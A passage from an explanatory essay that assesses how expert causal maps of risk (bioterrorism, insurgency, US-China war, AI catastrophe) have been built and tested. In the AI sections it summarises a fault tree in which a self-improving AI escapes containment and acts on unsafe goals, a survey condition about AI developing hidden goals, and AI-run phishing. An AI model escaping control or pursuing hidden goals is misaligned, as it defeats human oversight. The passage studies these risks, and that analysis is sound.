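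The trial of feedback on arrows came closest to testing a drawn map. Participants chose factors and arrows for a puzzle, saw other people's versions, and then revised their own. The researchers measured how far each version was from the correct network, and the revisions were substantially closer. But participants picked factors from a list, and the versions they saw came from a curated set that the researchers had collected earlier. A panel on AI risk has no such list and no correct network to compare its map with.

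### One arrow measured in a laboratory

A randomised trial can directly measure the effect that a single arrow represents, and researchers can ask experts to predict the result in advance. Active Site, a non-profit, did this for an arrow on many maps of AI risk, from access to language models to a novice's ability to do laboratory biology. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several language models available in summer 2025. The novices had eight weeks to complete three core tasks, including growing human cells, with little instruction.

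In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would complete all three tasks. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects.

| | Internet only | With language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
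| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Measured result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the measured rates and the superforecasters' were closest, with the biosecurity experts' in between. But the arrow's strength is the difference between the two columns, and the virologists and superforecasters were about equally wrong about that difference. The virologists' extra error was mostly in how well novices would do without help. These differences between medians are only a rough guide to what each person expected, and Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and that this is a single result.

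The trial was also small. About four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so it can't show that language models had no effect. Four successes would not have been surprising if the true rate with language models had been 10%, but a true rate of 27% would have produced about 21.

An error like this can change a ranking. Suppose experts give the arrow from oversight to testing a strength of 0.6 in the example map, and a trial finds that outside oversight doesn't improve testing at all. Under the linear rule, oversight's effect on accidents shrinks from 0.42 to 0.10, and oversight falls from third place to last, below race pressure at 0.32. An organisation with money for one trial should therefore test an arrow whose strength determines the ranking.

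### From one arrow to an epidemic

On a map of biological risk, a second arrow would run from novices' skill to an epidemic. Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the range was still more than 70-fold, so even those who were most accurate about the first arrow disagreed widely about the outcome.

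Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so this doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes an earlier survey, in which 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated how particular AI capabilities would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The experts also estimated that the risk would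 be 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but that protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic genetic material would bring it down to 0.4%.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so their forecast was at least five years off. Nobody can check their estimate of how much this would raise the risk of an epidemic in the same way, because a decade without such an epidemic would barely distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%. The chance of such a decade would be 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher.

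The two surveys' estimates are also hard to reconcile. The later survey took place after o3 had matched the virologists, so a panel that agreed with the earlier experts should have put the risk nearer 1.5% than 0.3%. The panels had different members, and the later panel may not have known about o3's result or may have thought the test unimportant. Maps built from the two panels' answers would give very different strengths to the arrow from AI capability to epidemics.

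### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

The experts in these surveys were also estimating what to expect if a factor were observed, not the effect of setting it. If told to assume that AI matches a team of virologists, they might reasonably infer that it is also better at planning and finding information, and raise their estimates for those reasons too. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) illustrates the problem with elections. If the Democrats win in 2026, a bad economy in 2027 may be more likely because an already bad economy helped them win, even if their policies do no harm.

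Alexander describes a possible remedy, which is to ask for forecasts under every combination of the relevant background conditions and compare cases that differ only in the factor of interest. Ten yes/no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but easy for an AI forecaster. This works only if the conditions include every important common cause, so omitted factors remain a problem.

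Even a well-posed causal forecast is hard to score, because we can observe what happens with a change or without it, but not both. The Forecasting Research Institute is using a strategy game called Freeciv to get around this. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it forward many times to see how the outcomes differ. They hope to learn how much less accurate AI forecasters are on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Map-makers could use the same kind of game to test whether the top-ranked factor on a player's causal map is the one that changes the outcome most.

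### How fast experts expected AI to advance

Forecasts of AI progress predict a factor's level, not an arrow's strength, but they show how well experts understand the system they are mapping. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved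 one in September 2026.

Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. Others have overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, AI 2027, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

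A wrong forecast of AI progress can leave a ranking of factors unchanged. Suppose AI becomes more powerful than the experts expected, so that undetected flaws cause an accident with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3. In the example network, the chance of an accident rises from 0.13 to 0.22 and every factor's swing becomes 2.2 times as large, so the order stays the same. The order would change if progress weakened some arrows more than others. That could easily happen if developers kept their tests up to date while regulators enforced rules written for older systems.

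### When expert judgement can be trusted

Experts can learn to judge causes well when they find out how their past judgements turned out. An angler who thinks that clearing water plants harms young pike can see what happens over the next few seasons. The cancer specialists had seen what became of the many patients they treated, and superforecasters are chosen for their scores on earlier forecasts. The virologists knew laboratory work much better than the superforecasters did, but they may rarely have seen untrained people attempt it without a teacher, which is what they had to predict.

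Experts who don't get clear feedback can be confident and still disagree. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts held fundamentally different views of how the cold war was going. People who work on AI risk also lack clear feedback on the largest questions, though they do get it on smaller ones, such as whether a new test finds more flaws.

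For experts' maps to be accurate, the system also has to have changed little since they gained their experience. Pike biology changes slowly, but AI changes faster, and the superforecasters who came closest in the laboratory trial belong to the group that Todd found furthest off on AI progress. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so many forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The causal link measured in the laboratory trial may not last either, because the trial tested models from summer 2025. The forecasters expected a repeat in 2030 with newer models to find a success rate of 11%, up from 5.2% in 2025, and they may again have underestimated how quickly models improve.

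Experts' judgments are most reliable for outcomes that have occurred often enough to count. The arrows in the example map differ in this respect. Developers can measure how many flaws remain after thorough testing, and can repeat the measurement for each new system. Regulators could learn within a few years whether audits lead to more testing. But there have been few or no serious accidents from which to estimate how often a flaw leads to one. Analysts could use minor incidents instead if they assume that catastrophes have the same causes and differ only in scale. The pessimists in the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues would probably reject that assumption, because they fear a superintelligence that escapes human control, and analysts could not estimate how often that happens from minor incidents.

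## How have such maps been used in security and technology policy?

Security agencies, like people who study AI risk, want to prevent rare events and depend heavily on experts' judgement. US government bodies have therefore paid for expert-drawn maps of terrorism and biological attack, and researchers have drawn similar maps of great-power war and energy policy.

### Public support for terrorism

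In 2012 RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published *Understanding and Influencing Public Support for Insurgency and Terrorism*. The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, the Pentagon's office for countering roadside bombs, had requested the study.

The researchers drew a factor tree, a causal map whose arrows all lead towards one outcome, in this case public support for a violent group. Four factors affect that support directly: how effective the organisation is, what motivates people to support it, whether they see its violence as legitimate, and whether they accept the costs and risks. As a first approximation, support requires all four. Each factor has its own causes, such as leadership or intimidation, and usually any one of these may be enough to produce it. Some arrows have both a plus and a minus sign because the cause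 can increase or reduce support. Religious beliefs, for example, led some Muslims to support al-Qaeda's violence and others to condemn it.

The researchers compared the tree with al-Qaeda, the Taliban in Afghanistan, the Kurdish PKK in Turkey and the Maoists in Nepal. They scored each lower-level factor 1 if absent, 2 if present and 3 if noteworthy. Leadership, identity, duty and honour, and intimidation scored 3 in all four cases. Rewards such as money and power scored 1 in every case except the Taliban.

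RAND calls this evaluation largely qualitative and somewhat subjective. The researchers revised the tree as they worked through the cases, so its fit to those cases is not an independent test. They chose some cases because doctoral fellows from Turkey and Nepal were available to study insurgencies at home. A bigger problem is that all four groups had won some public support, and the study had no unsupported groups for comparison. A factor found in all four cases might be just as common among groups without public support. RAND notes that grievances and identity are common everywhere, while support for insurgency builds up only sometimes.

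A high score also doesn't make a factor a leverage point. Leadership scored 3 for the PKK, but its leader, Abdullah Öcalan, still dominated the movement after more than a decade in prison, and the movement still had support. RAND advised officials to draw a separate tree for each part of the population, choose feasible actions, look for ways these could backfire, and adjust as they saw the results. It did not tell them to attack the top-scoring factors.

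Some of this work reached its intended audience, though that isn't evidence that it changed any policy. Davis (2012), in *Influencing Violent Extremist Organizations and Their Supporters without Adverse Side Effects*, collected material for a Defense Department project, including an application to public support. Davis and O'Mahony (2013), in *A Computational Model of Public Support for Insurgency and Terrorism*, turned the factor tree into a computer model, which they called a prototype.

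Osoba and Kosko turned the same tree into a fuzzy cognitive map with 34 factors and arrow strengths based on the al-Qaeda case. They added arrows between the four main factors, factors for past successes and failures, and a weak arrow from public support to itself, because public opinion tends to persist.

Converting one kind of map into another can change its meaning even if the new map keeps every arrow. A fuzzy map normally adds up the effects of a factor's causes, so it doesn't automatically require all four to be present. If each of the four main factors had an arrow of 0.25 to public support and the threshold were zero, any one of them would switch support on. The analyst would have to raise the threshold to 0.75 to restore the original rule that all four must be present.

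Osoba and Kosko also showed that an algorithm could learn the strength of one arrow from a data series. But they generated the data from the model itself, so this tested only the algorithm and gave no evidence of the arrow's real strength.

### The Thucydides trap

The political scientist Graham Allison uses the term "Thucydides trap" for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a dominant one. He examined 16 such rivalries since the fifteenth century and found that 12 ended in war. Osoba and Kosko translated his analysis of the United States and China into a fuzzy cognitive map with 17 factors. They did this to demonstrate the method, not to advise a government.

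They inferred the strengths of the arrows from Allison's text. These are the arrows that lead directly to war:

| Factor | Strength |
|---|---|
| Fear, sense of entitlement, clash of national interests | +0.3 each |
| War already under way | +0.2 |
| Friction between alliances, military momentum | +0.17 each |
| Geographic distance, nuclear deterrence | −0.2 each |
| Shared culture | −0.1 |

The researchers then ran the map for every combination of inputs. Of these, 19.3% led to lasting peace and the rest to some kind of war. When they replaced every strength with 1 or −1, the share that ended in peace fell to 14.7%. Distance, nuclear deterrence, diplomatic channels, shared culture and economic interdependence were common in the peaceful scenarios of both versions. This suggests that the overall pattern doesn't depend much on exact strengths, but both versions have the same factors and arrows,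 so the comparison doesn't test those.

The 80% share is not a probability of war because the calculation counts every combination equally. Half of the combinations have no nuclear deterrence, although both countries have nuclear weapons. The share also depends on which factors the map-makers listed. Adding one on/off factor that always prevented war would raise the peaceful share from 19% to about 60%, even if that factor never occurred in reality, because half of the new combinations would include it.

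Allison's historical figure of 12 wars in 16 cases, or 75%, doesn't confirm the map's similar result, because Allison counted past rivalries, while the map's share comes from counting artificial scenarios.

The map also produces odd leverage points. Osoba and Kosko tried a scenario with a strong US military posture, a dominant Chinese economy, American resentment of China, economic interdependence, nuclear deterrence and working diplomatic channels. The map settled on a prediction of war after four steps. When they switched off either the US military posture or China's economic dominance, it no longer predicted war. The map's only arrow from US military posture leads to fear, and it has no arrow for conventional forces deterring an attack. Weaker US forces can therefore never make war more likely in this map, and someone using it to look for leverage points might conclude that the United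 States should disarm.

Switching on shared culture prevented war, but changing geographic distance did not. This is also hard to explain from the published strengths, because distance has the stronger direct arrow against war. Anyone who wanted to act on the map would first have to find out why the two results differ.

The follow-up, *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026), used a language model to draw the maps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read Allison's 2015 magazine essay on the trap in three overlapping parts and drew a map of each. Panda and colleagues averaged the three maps, then used a formula modelled on Bayes' theorem to calculate four more. When they kept the rising power's ambition and entitlement switched on, seven of the eight maps predicted war.

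All eight maps come from one essay, and the researchers calculated five of them from the other three, so the seven that agree are not independent opinions. The exception was the map of the essay's last part, so the prediction depended on which paragraphs the model was given.

The maps also changed when the researchers cut the essay into a different number of pieces. The table shows the results for pieces that did not overlap.

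| Pieces | Factors | Arrows | Long-run patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | 19 | 23 | 1 |
| 8 | 25 | 29 | 6 |
| 16 | 28 | 42 | 2 |

With four pieces or fewer, all activity in the map died out unless someone held a factor on. Richer behaviour appeared only with eight or more. Panda and colleagues think the larger maps capture more of the essay's information, which is plausible, but they had no correct map to compare them with. Whether Allison's argument appeared to contain lasting feedback therefore depended on the number of pieces, which was a software setting.

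Neither study compared its predictions with events. A fuzzy map's predictions have no dates, so a year of peace between the two countries would neither support nor contradict a prediction of war.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In 2004 a White House directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research and preparedness. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute and completed the first assessment in 2006. That assessment, described in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), ranked 28 agents, 27 of them natural and one a drug-resistant form of anthrax, by the risk from a deliberate release.

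The assessment used an event tree, which branches at each stage of an attack, from the decision to attack, through the choice of target and agent, to the casualties. Dozens of experts on biological weapons supplied the probabilities, and computer models of disease estimated the harm. As in a Bayesian network, the analyst multiplies probabilities along each path, and no path leads back to its start.

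DHS asked for an outside review, which became the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The council, part of the US National Academies, found mathematical mistakes, needlessly complicated probability models and a level of detail far beyond what the data could support, which created an illusion of precision. Parnell, who chaired the review committee, adds with colleagues that the disease models needed values that nobody had measured for any agent on the list, even anthrax.

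The assessment also ranked threats, not ways to reduce them, so officials could not easily use it to compare the effects of defences. An agent could rank first because no good defence against it existed, in which case money spent on a lower-ranked agent might save more lives.

### Attackers who adapt

The committee objected mainly that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes or equipment failures. Parnell and colleagues illustrate the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center and to their using planes as weapons, and multiplying those probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

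The example is weaker than it looks. Any particular plot is unlikely in advance, but adding up all the possible plots can still give a large total risk. The objection is stronger when somebody uses the tree to choose a defence, because attackers can respond to that defence.

Suppose attackers can use agent A, which would cause 100 units of harm, or agent B, which would cause 80. Experts think 70% of attackers would choose A and 30% would choose B. A vaccine would reduce A's harm to 20 units. For the same money, better hospitals would reduce the harm from either agent by 40%. The table shows the expected harm from one attack.

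| | No new defence | Vaccine against A | Better hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' choices stay fixed | 94 | 38 | 56 |
| Attackers always choose the more harmful agent | 100 | 80 | 60 |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine is the better choice. If attackers adapt, they switch to B once the vaccine exists, and better hospitals do more good than the vaccine. In that case, an analyst who used the experts' original probabilities would pick the wrong leverage point, even if those probabilities were exactly right when the experts gave them.

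In a causal map, this problem would appear as a missing arrow from defences to the attackers' choice. An analyst could add the arrow, but the experts would then have to give new probabilities for every combination of defences. With 28 agents, each either defended against or not, there are more than 268 million combinations. A draft of the committee's report therefore argued that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

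Parnell and colleagues list three ways to model attackers. The first is a decision model, which treats the attackers' moves as choices they make to achieve their goals and matters outside their control as uncertain. The second is a three-level model, in which the defender invests, the attacker responds to the defences it can see, and the defender reacts to the attack with the resources those investments provided. The third is a game-theoretic model, in which both sides choose strategies and the consequences vary at random.

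DHS (2008) disputed the criticism before the final report came out. Its technical review of the draft said the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and abilities when they gave their probabilities, an idea a committee member had defended at a meeting in 2007. DHS also argued that the proposed models assumed attackers knew too much. Even the US government couldn't always predict the consequences of a biological attack, so terrorists could hardly be sure of choosing the worst one. According to DHS, a realistic model would need data on what attackers believe would happen, and there were none.

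This is a good objection to the bottom row of the table, where every attacker knows which agent is worse and can obtain it. The vaccine remains the better choice as long as fewer than about 44% of the attackers who would have used A switch to B. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many attackers would notice a defence and be able to change their plans, which experts could at least try to estimate.

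The reply only partly answers the committee. Experts can take an attacker's intelligence into account when they judge today's threats, so their ranking of those threats may be reasonable. But their probabilities describe how attackers respond to today's defences, and evaluating a new defence requires knowing how attackers would respond to it.

DHS also said that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real and that it had not affected the results. It reported that a simpler analysis, run alongside the event tree, had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. That agreement is evidence that the priorities were repeatable, but not that they were accurate, and biological attacks have been too rare to test their accuracy well.

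The review influenced later work. DHS promised to include all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in future assessments, and it had already put several into the 2008 edition. Parnell and colleagues thought the committee's main findings still held after the changes in that edition.

Companies can also adapt, as terrorists do. In the example map, companies that face audits of one kind of testing might move staff there from another kind, which would weaken the arrow from testing to undetected flaws. A feedback loop can't represent this, because it changes the levels of the factors but not the strengths of the arrows, which an actor can also change by finding a way around a rule.

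### Nuclear energy and Brexit

An older example from civilian technology policy is Duperrin and Godet's 1973 study of nuclear energy, which used MICMAC to rank factors. The ranking is hard to check against the more than fifty years of history since then, because MICMAC doesn't predict how much nuclear power a country will build, or what would happen if someone changed the top-ranked factor.

A 2018 map of Brexit's effects on the supply and use of energy, water and food in the United Kingdom should be easier to check. Osoba and Kosko cite it as an example of using fuzzy cognitive maps to study how different Brexit scenarios could affect energy demand. Britain left the European Union in 2020, so a researcher can now look up what happened to demand. However, the pandemic began that year and gas prices rose sharply soon afterwards, so the researcher would need to estimate what demand would have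 been without Brexit. Even then, the researcher could compare only the direction of the change, because a fuzzy value has no unit such as kilowatt-hours.

### What risk-management standards expect

Organisations that want to draw a causal map can follow IEC 31010:2019, a leading international standard on techniques for assessing risk. As Koessler and Schuett explain, risk assessment has three steps: identifying risks; analysing their causes, consequences and likelihood; and evaluating whether they are acceptable. The standard places causal mapping in the analysis step, as an exploratory technique that helps a group understand how causes and consequences interact.

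Koessler and Schuett mention fuzzy versions of causal maps that add numbers, but say that people don't typically use the technique that way. Deciding what to do about a risk comes after mapping, in a stage called risk treatment. The map can still help then, since knowing how risks interact may show where precautions would be most effective. But the standard's description doesn't present a factor's position on the map as a measure of what changing it would achieve.

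The 2006 bioterrorism assessment was meant to do much more than causal mapping as the standard describes it. It combined analysis with a ranking meant to guide spending, and critics objected most strongly to using it to make decisions. RAND's factor tree was closer to the standard's idea, because it gave officials a list of possible causes to look for in a particular country and left the choice of action to them.

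Koessler and Schuett recommend the Delphi technique more strongly than causal mapping for estimating likelihoods. Experts answer questions separately, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and revise their own, usually over two to four rounds. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of the technique's long-term accuracy, in which a panel forecast changes in the US mental health profession over 30 years and was right about whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur.

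They advise companies to use several techniques together, update causal maps as knowledge improves, and set up procedures that ensure the results affect decisions. A company could follow the last piece of advice by writing down, before the experts begin, which decision the map is for and what result would change that decision.

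## What have causal maps of AI risk found so far?

Researchers have been mapping the causes of AI catastrophe since at least 2016. The earlier maps show only which events could lead to which, while some recent ones put a probability or a dollar amount on each step of an attack. In nearly all of them, the researchers chose the connections between factors themselves and asked experts for other input, such as a list of obstacles, ratings or probabilities. The maps therefore reflect less expert agreement about causes than the number of experts involved might suggest.

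### Six conditions for a superintelligence catastrophe

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. In their scenario, people build an AI that improves itself again and again until it can take control from humanity, and it then causes a global disaster. They took the structure from published work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and other writers on superintelligence, and did not question a panel. The disaster requires six conditions:

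- AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start this process.
- Efforts to contain the AI fail.
- People's efforts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

An analyst could calculate the chance of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the six conditions, each conditional on the earlier ones. Halving any of the six would then halve the chance of catastrophe, so the tree alone ranks them equally. The best condition to work on is the one whose probability people can reduce the most, but Barrett and Baum did not estimate how much each could be reduced. They gave no probabilities because many were highly uncertain.

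Barrett and Baum also drew five ways to intervene: boards that review risky research, encouragement for safety research, technology that enhances human abilities, restrictions built into an AI, and AIs that restrain other AIs. A count of arrows would favour encouraging safety research, which has 30, over enhancing human abilities, which has three, but partly because of how they drew the tree. They divided the failure of safe goals into 15 kinds, each of which could happen before or during the AI's self-improvement, and drew an arrow from safety research to each of the 30 resulting cases.

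The most useful part of the tree is a junction they left open. It joins several measures that developers could build into an AI before it starts to improve itself, such as goals that stay the same as it does so. They did not know whether one working measure would be enough or all of them had to work, so they labelled the junction "AND/OR?" and called this a key uncertainty.

Where the leverage is depends on the answer. Suppose two measures fail independently, one 10% of the time and the other 50%, and a research programme can cut either failure rate by five percentage points. The table shows the chance that the AI ends up with unsafe goals.

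| | One working measure is enough | Both measures must work |
|---|---|---|
| No research programme | 5% | 55% |
| Programme improves the stronger measure | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| Programme improves the weaker measure | 4.5% | 50.5% |

The programme should improve the stronger of the two measures if either one is enough, and the weaker one if both must work. An analyst who gets the factors, arrows and failure rates right could therefore still choose the wrong leverage point by misjudging how the causes combine.

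### Competition as a cause of other risks

A fault tree has no loops, so it can't show how an accident or an arms race reinforces itself. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) is mainly about this kind of feedback. Kilian uses "structural risk" to mean danger that comes from how AI and society change each other, and not only from a single malfunction or attacker. Kilian traces three drivers of this risk (trust, power and incentives) at every level from individuals to the whole world. For example, a government that doesn't trust a rival to hold back may put untested AI into its weapons, which gives the rival a reason to do the same.

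Kilian's causal loop diagram has two amplifying loops. One runs through the information people rely on, where disinformation lowers trust, and the other runs through imbalances of power. Kilian drew the diagram as an example of how these drivers could connect to accidents and misuse, and did not use it to rank the factors.

In Kilian's account, competition creates other risks. Companies that fear falling behind release systems early and may cut corners on safety. Governments that fear their rivals put public money into AI, which speeds up the race between companies. The evidence is mostly historical. For instance, all sides thought unrestricted submarine warfare unthinkable before the First World War, but adopted it once one side had used it. Such cases show that rivalry can change what governments will accept, but not how much easing competition would reduce AI accidents.

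Changes in competition that had an unrelated cause would provide better evidence. If a court order or a factory fire delayed one company's next model, researchers could check whether its rivals then tested their own models for longer and had fewer incidents. Comparing periods of intense and mild competition would provide weaker evidence, because a technical breakthrough can both intensify competition and make new systems harder to test. Researchers would also have to repeat the first kind of study for each risk that competition supposedly creates.

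Those separate effects matter because a factor can have a weak effect on each outcome but a strong effect overall. In the fuzzy version of the example map, race pressure changes serious accidents by 0.27, while undetected flaws change them by 0.60. Suppose race pressure also has an effect of 0.27 on both the theft of AI models and the military use of untested AI, and undetected flaws affect neither. Race pressure's effects then total 0.81, so it ranks above undetected flaws for someone who cares equally about all three outcomes. A ranking for accidents alone therefore doesn't show whether competition is the most important cause of AI risk in general.

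Kilian proposes an index to track structural risk, with four parts: how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces build it into their work, how well policy keeps up, and how much people depend on it. Much of the data already exists in sources such as the OECD's and Stanford University's AI statistics. The index would measure the levels of factors but not the arrows between them, so it could not show what slowing the spread of AI would achieve. Kilian also suggests simulating companies, states and malicious actors that follow simple rules. The modeller would need evidence for the rules they chose, just as a map-maker needs evidence for arrows.

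### Milestones that could give early warning

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes a method for identifying advances in AI that would make many others possible. Experts list milestones on the way to some major event, then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would help unlock. The paper calls a milestone a canary, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air, if it has many outgoing arrows or is a bottleneck that other milestones can't get around.

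To try the method, they used interviews with 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. The interviewer had asked what prevented machine learning from matching an average adult on the abilities needed for economically relevant work. Cremer and Whittlestone turned the answers into milestones and then drew all the arrows themselves, so they described the map as far from definitive. It gave three canaries:

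- Abstract representations, in which an AI breaks an input into separate elements that it can recombine. Cremer and Whittlestone thought this would support grammar, mathematical reasoning, the formation of concepts and flexible memory.
- Flexible memory, which lets an AI store knowledge, recognise when it applies and use it again. They expected this to help an AI to keep learning and to reinterpret old data.
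- The use of concepts that nobody can see in a scene, such as number or intention.

AI has since advanced a long way on some of the abilities that the canaries were supposed to lead to. Language models write grammatical text, and Todd reports that AI had solved most of the FrontierMath problems by September 2026. If the map was right, AI must have acquired suitable abstract representations before then. Confirming this would require a test for such representations and the date AI first passed it. Without those, we can't tell whether the canary came first or AI learned mathematics by another route.

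The method also assumes a delay between a canary and the milestones that follow, as Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge. More computing power could remove that delay by improving many abilities at once. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) pointed to growing evidence that more computing power can bring unexpected gains. In a map, computing power would then be a common cause of the canary and the later milestones, and the canary would give little warning.

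Cremer and Whittlestone's other illustration, about AI that manipulates voters, was entirely hypothetical. They supposed that people stop talking to automated accounts once they recognise them, so better language skills would make manipulation cheaper. Unconvincing language is a much smaller obstacle now. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or money. An automated system that researched its targets and wrote to them got 54% of them to click, about the same as human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Whether AI also changes election results depends on further causal links, from convincing messages to changed minds and votes.

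A canary is something to watch, so it differs from a leverage point. Regulators might restrict research on a canary, or they might leave it alone and use the warning to prepare. Cremer and Whittlestone worry that a good map could speed up dangerous progress by showing researchers which problems to solve.

They expected research to break vague milestones into smaller ones, and this could change which milestones on their maps had the most arrows. They made numbers optional, warning that numbers might give a false sense of certainty on very broad questions but could help in narrower fields with more evidence. They also accepted that only trials would show how accurate the method is.

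### Ratings from a survey

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey surveyed many more people, but asked about possible futures instead of arrows. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as race dynamics and the speed of progress, each with three or four possible conditions, 47 in all. Respondents rated how likely each condition was and how much it would affect security and stability. The researchers received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, from people in AI companies, universities and government, and from AI safety forums and conferences. Ratings varied much more among self-described beginners than among self-described experts.

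The highest impact ratings went to a sudden leap in AI's abilities (88 out of 100), an AI arms race (86) and AI that seeks influence (84). The researchers did not rank dimensions by how much difference they make, but their averages can be used to roughly estimate the swings a tornado chart would show. The table covers four of the 14 dimensions.

| Dimension | Highest impact rating | Lowest impact rating | Difference |
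|---|---|---|---|
| Race dynamics | Arms race, 86 | Cooperation, 13 | 73 |
| Speed of AI's advance | Fast, 88 | Slow, 20 | 68 |
| Companies' safety standards | Declining, 79 | Ideal, 12 | 67 |
| International governance | Weak, 73 | Strong, 15 | 58 |

Race dynamics has the largest difference of the 14, at 73, which fits the idea that competition is a major cause of risk. But respondents were judging worlds in which they observed an arms race, and they may have imagined that secrecy and weak governance came with it. Ending the race and changing nothing else might have a much smaller effect than the difference suggests.

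The likelihood ratings can't be treated as probabilities. Respondents gave 42 to high-level AI arriving within 20 years, 66 to it arriving in 20 to 40 years, and 43 to it arriving later. At most one of these can happen, so probabilities would add up to no more than 100, but the ratings add up to 151 because the researchers asked people to rate each condition separately.

The problem gets worse when Kilian and colleagues combine conditions by averaging. Respondents' average likelihood ratings were 0.51 for artificial general intelligence and 0.55 for a competitive transition, so they gave the pair a likelihood of 0.53. But a pair can't be more likely than its less likely member, which here is rated 0.51. If the ratings were probabilities and the two conditions were independent, the pair would have a probability of 0.28. The researchers sorted 1,120 such pairs into four groups and built a scenario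 from each. The scenarios may still serve their purpose of helping planners imagine different futures, but the likelihoods are no guide to which one will happen.

Kilian and colleagues also turned the ratings into a network by linking conditions whose ratings were correlated. One of its two main clusters leans towards slow progress and widely shared AI, and the other towards a fast leap that concentrates power. This split looks much like the one between optimists and pessimists in Koçak and colleagues' podcast study. Four conditions connected the clusters: system failures, AI with the wrong goals, AI that develops hidden goals of its own, and the arrival of high-level AI in 20 to 40 years. Kilian and colleagues took the network's links as a sign that a change in one condition could influence another. A simpler explanation is that worried people rate many bad outcomes as likely, which would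 correlate those ratings even if no outcome caused another.

This network is closer to a map of which beliefs go together than to a causal map. Its links have no direction, so nobody can use them to predict what would happen if a policy changed one condition. The last of the four central conditions is also a date, which can hardly be a lever in itself.

### Putting numbers on cyber attacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, put numbers on much narrower scenarios. A scenario might be a criminal group that uses malicious software to extort money from companies. For each one, they calculate

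yearly damage = number of groups × attacks per group × chance of success × damage per success

They break an attack's chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then installing the software. A Bayesian network combines the steps, with gates for cases where attackers need every step, need only one of several, or must choose between them. The researchers first estimate each number for attackers who use little or no AI, then estimate how it would change with AI of various abilities, measured by benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

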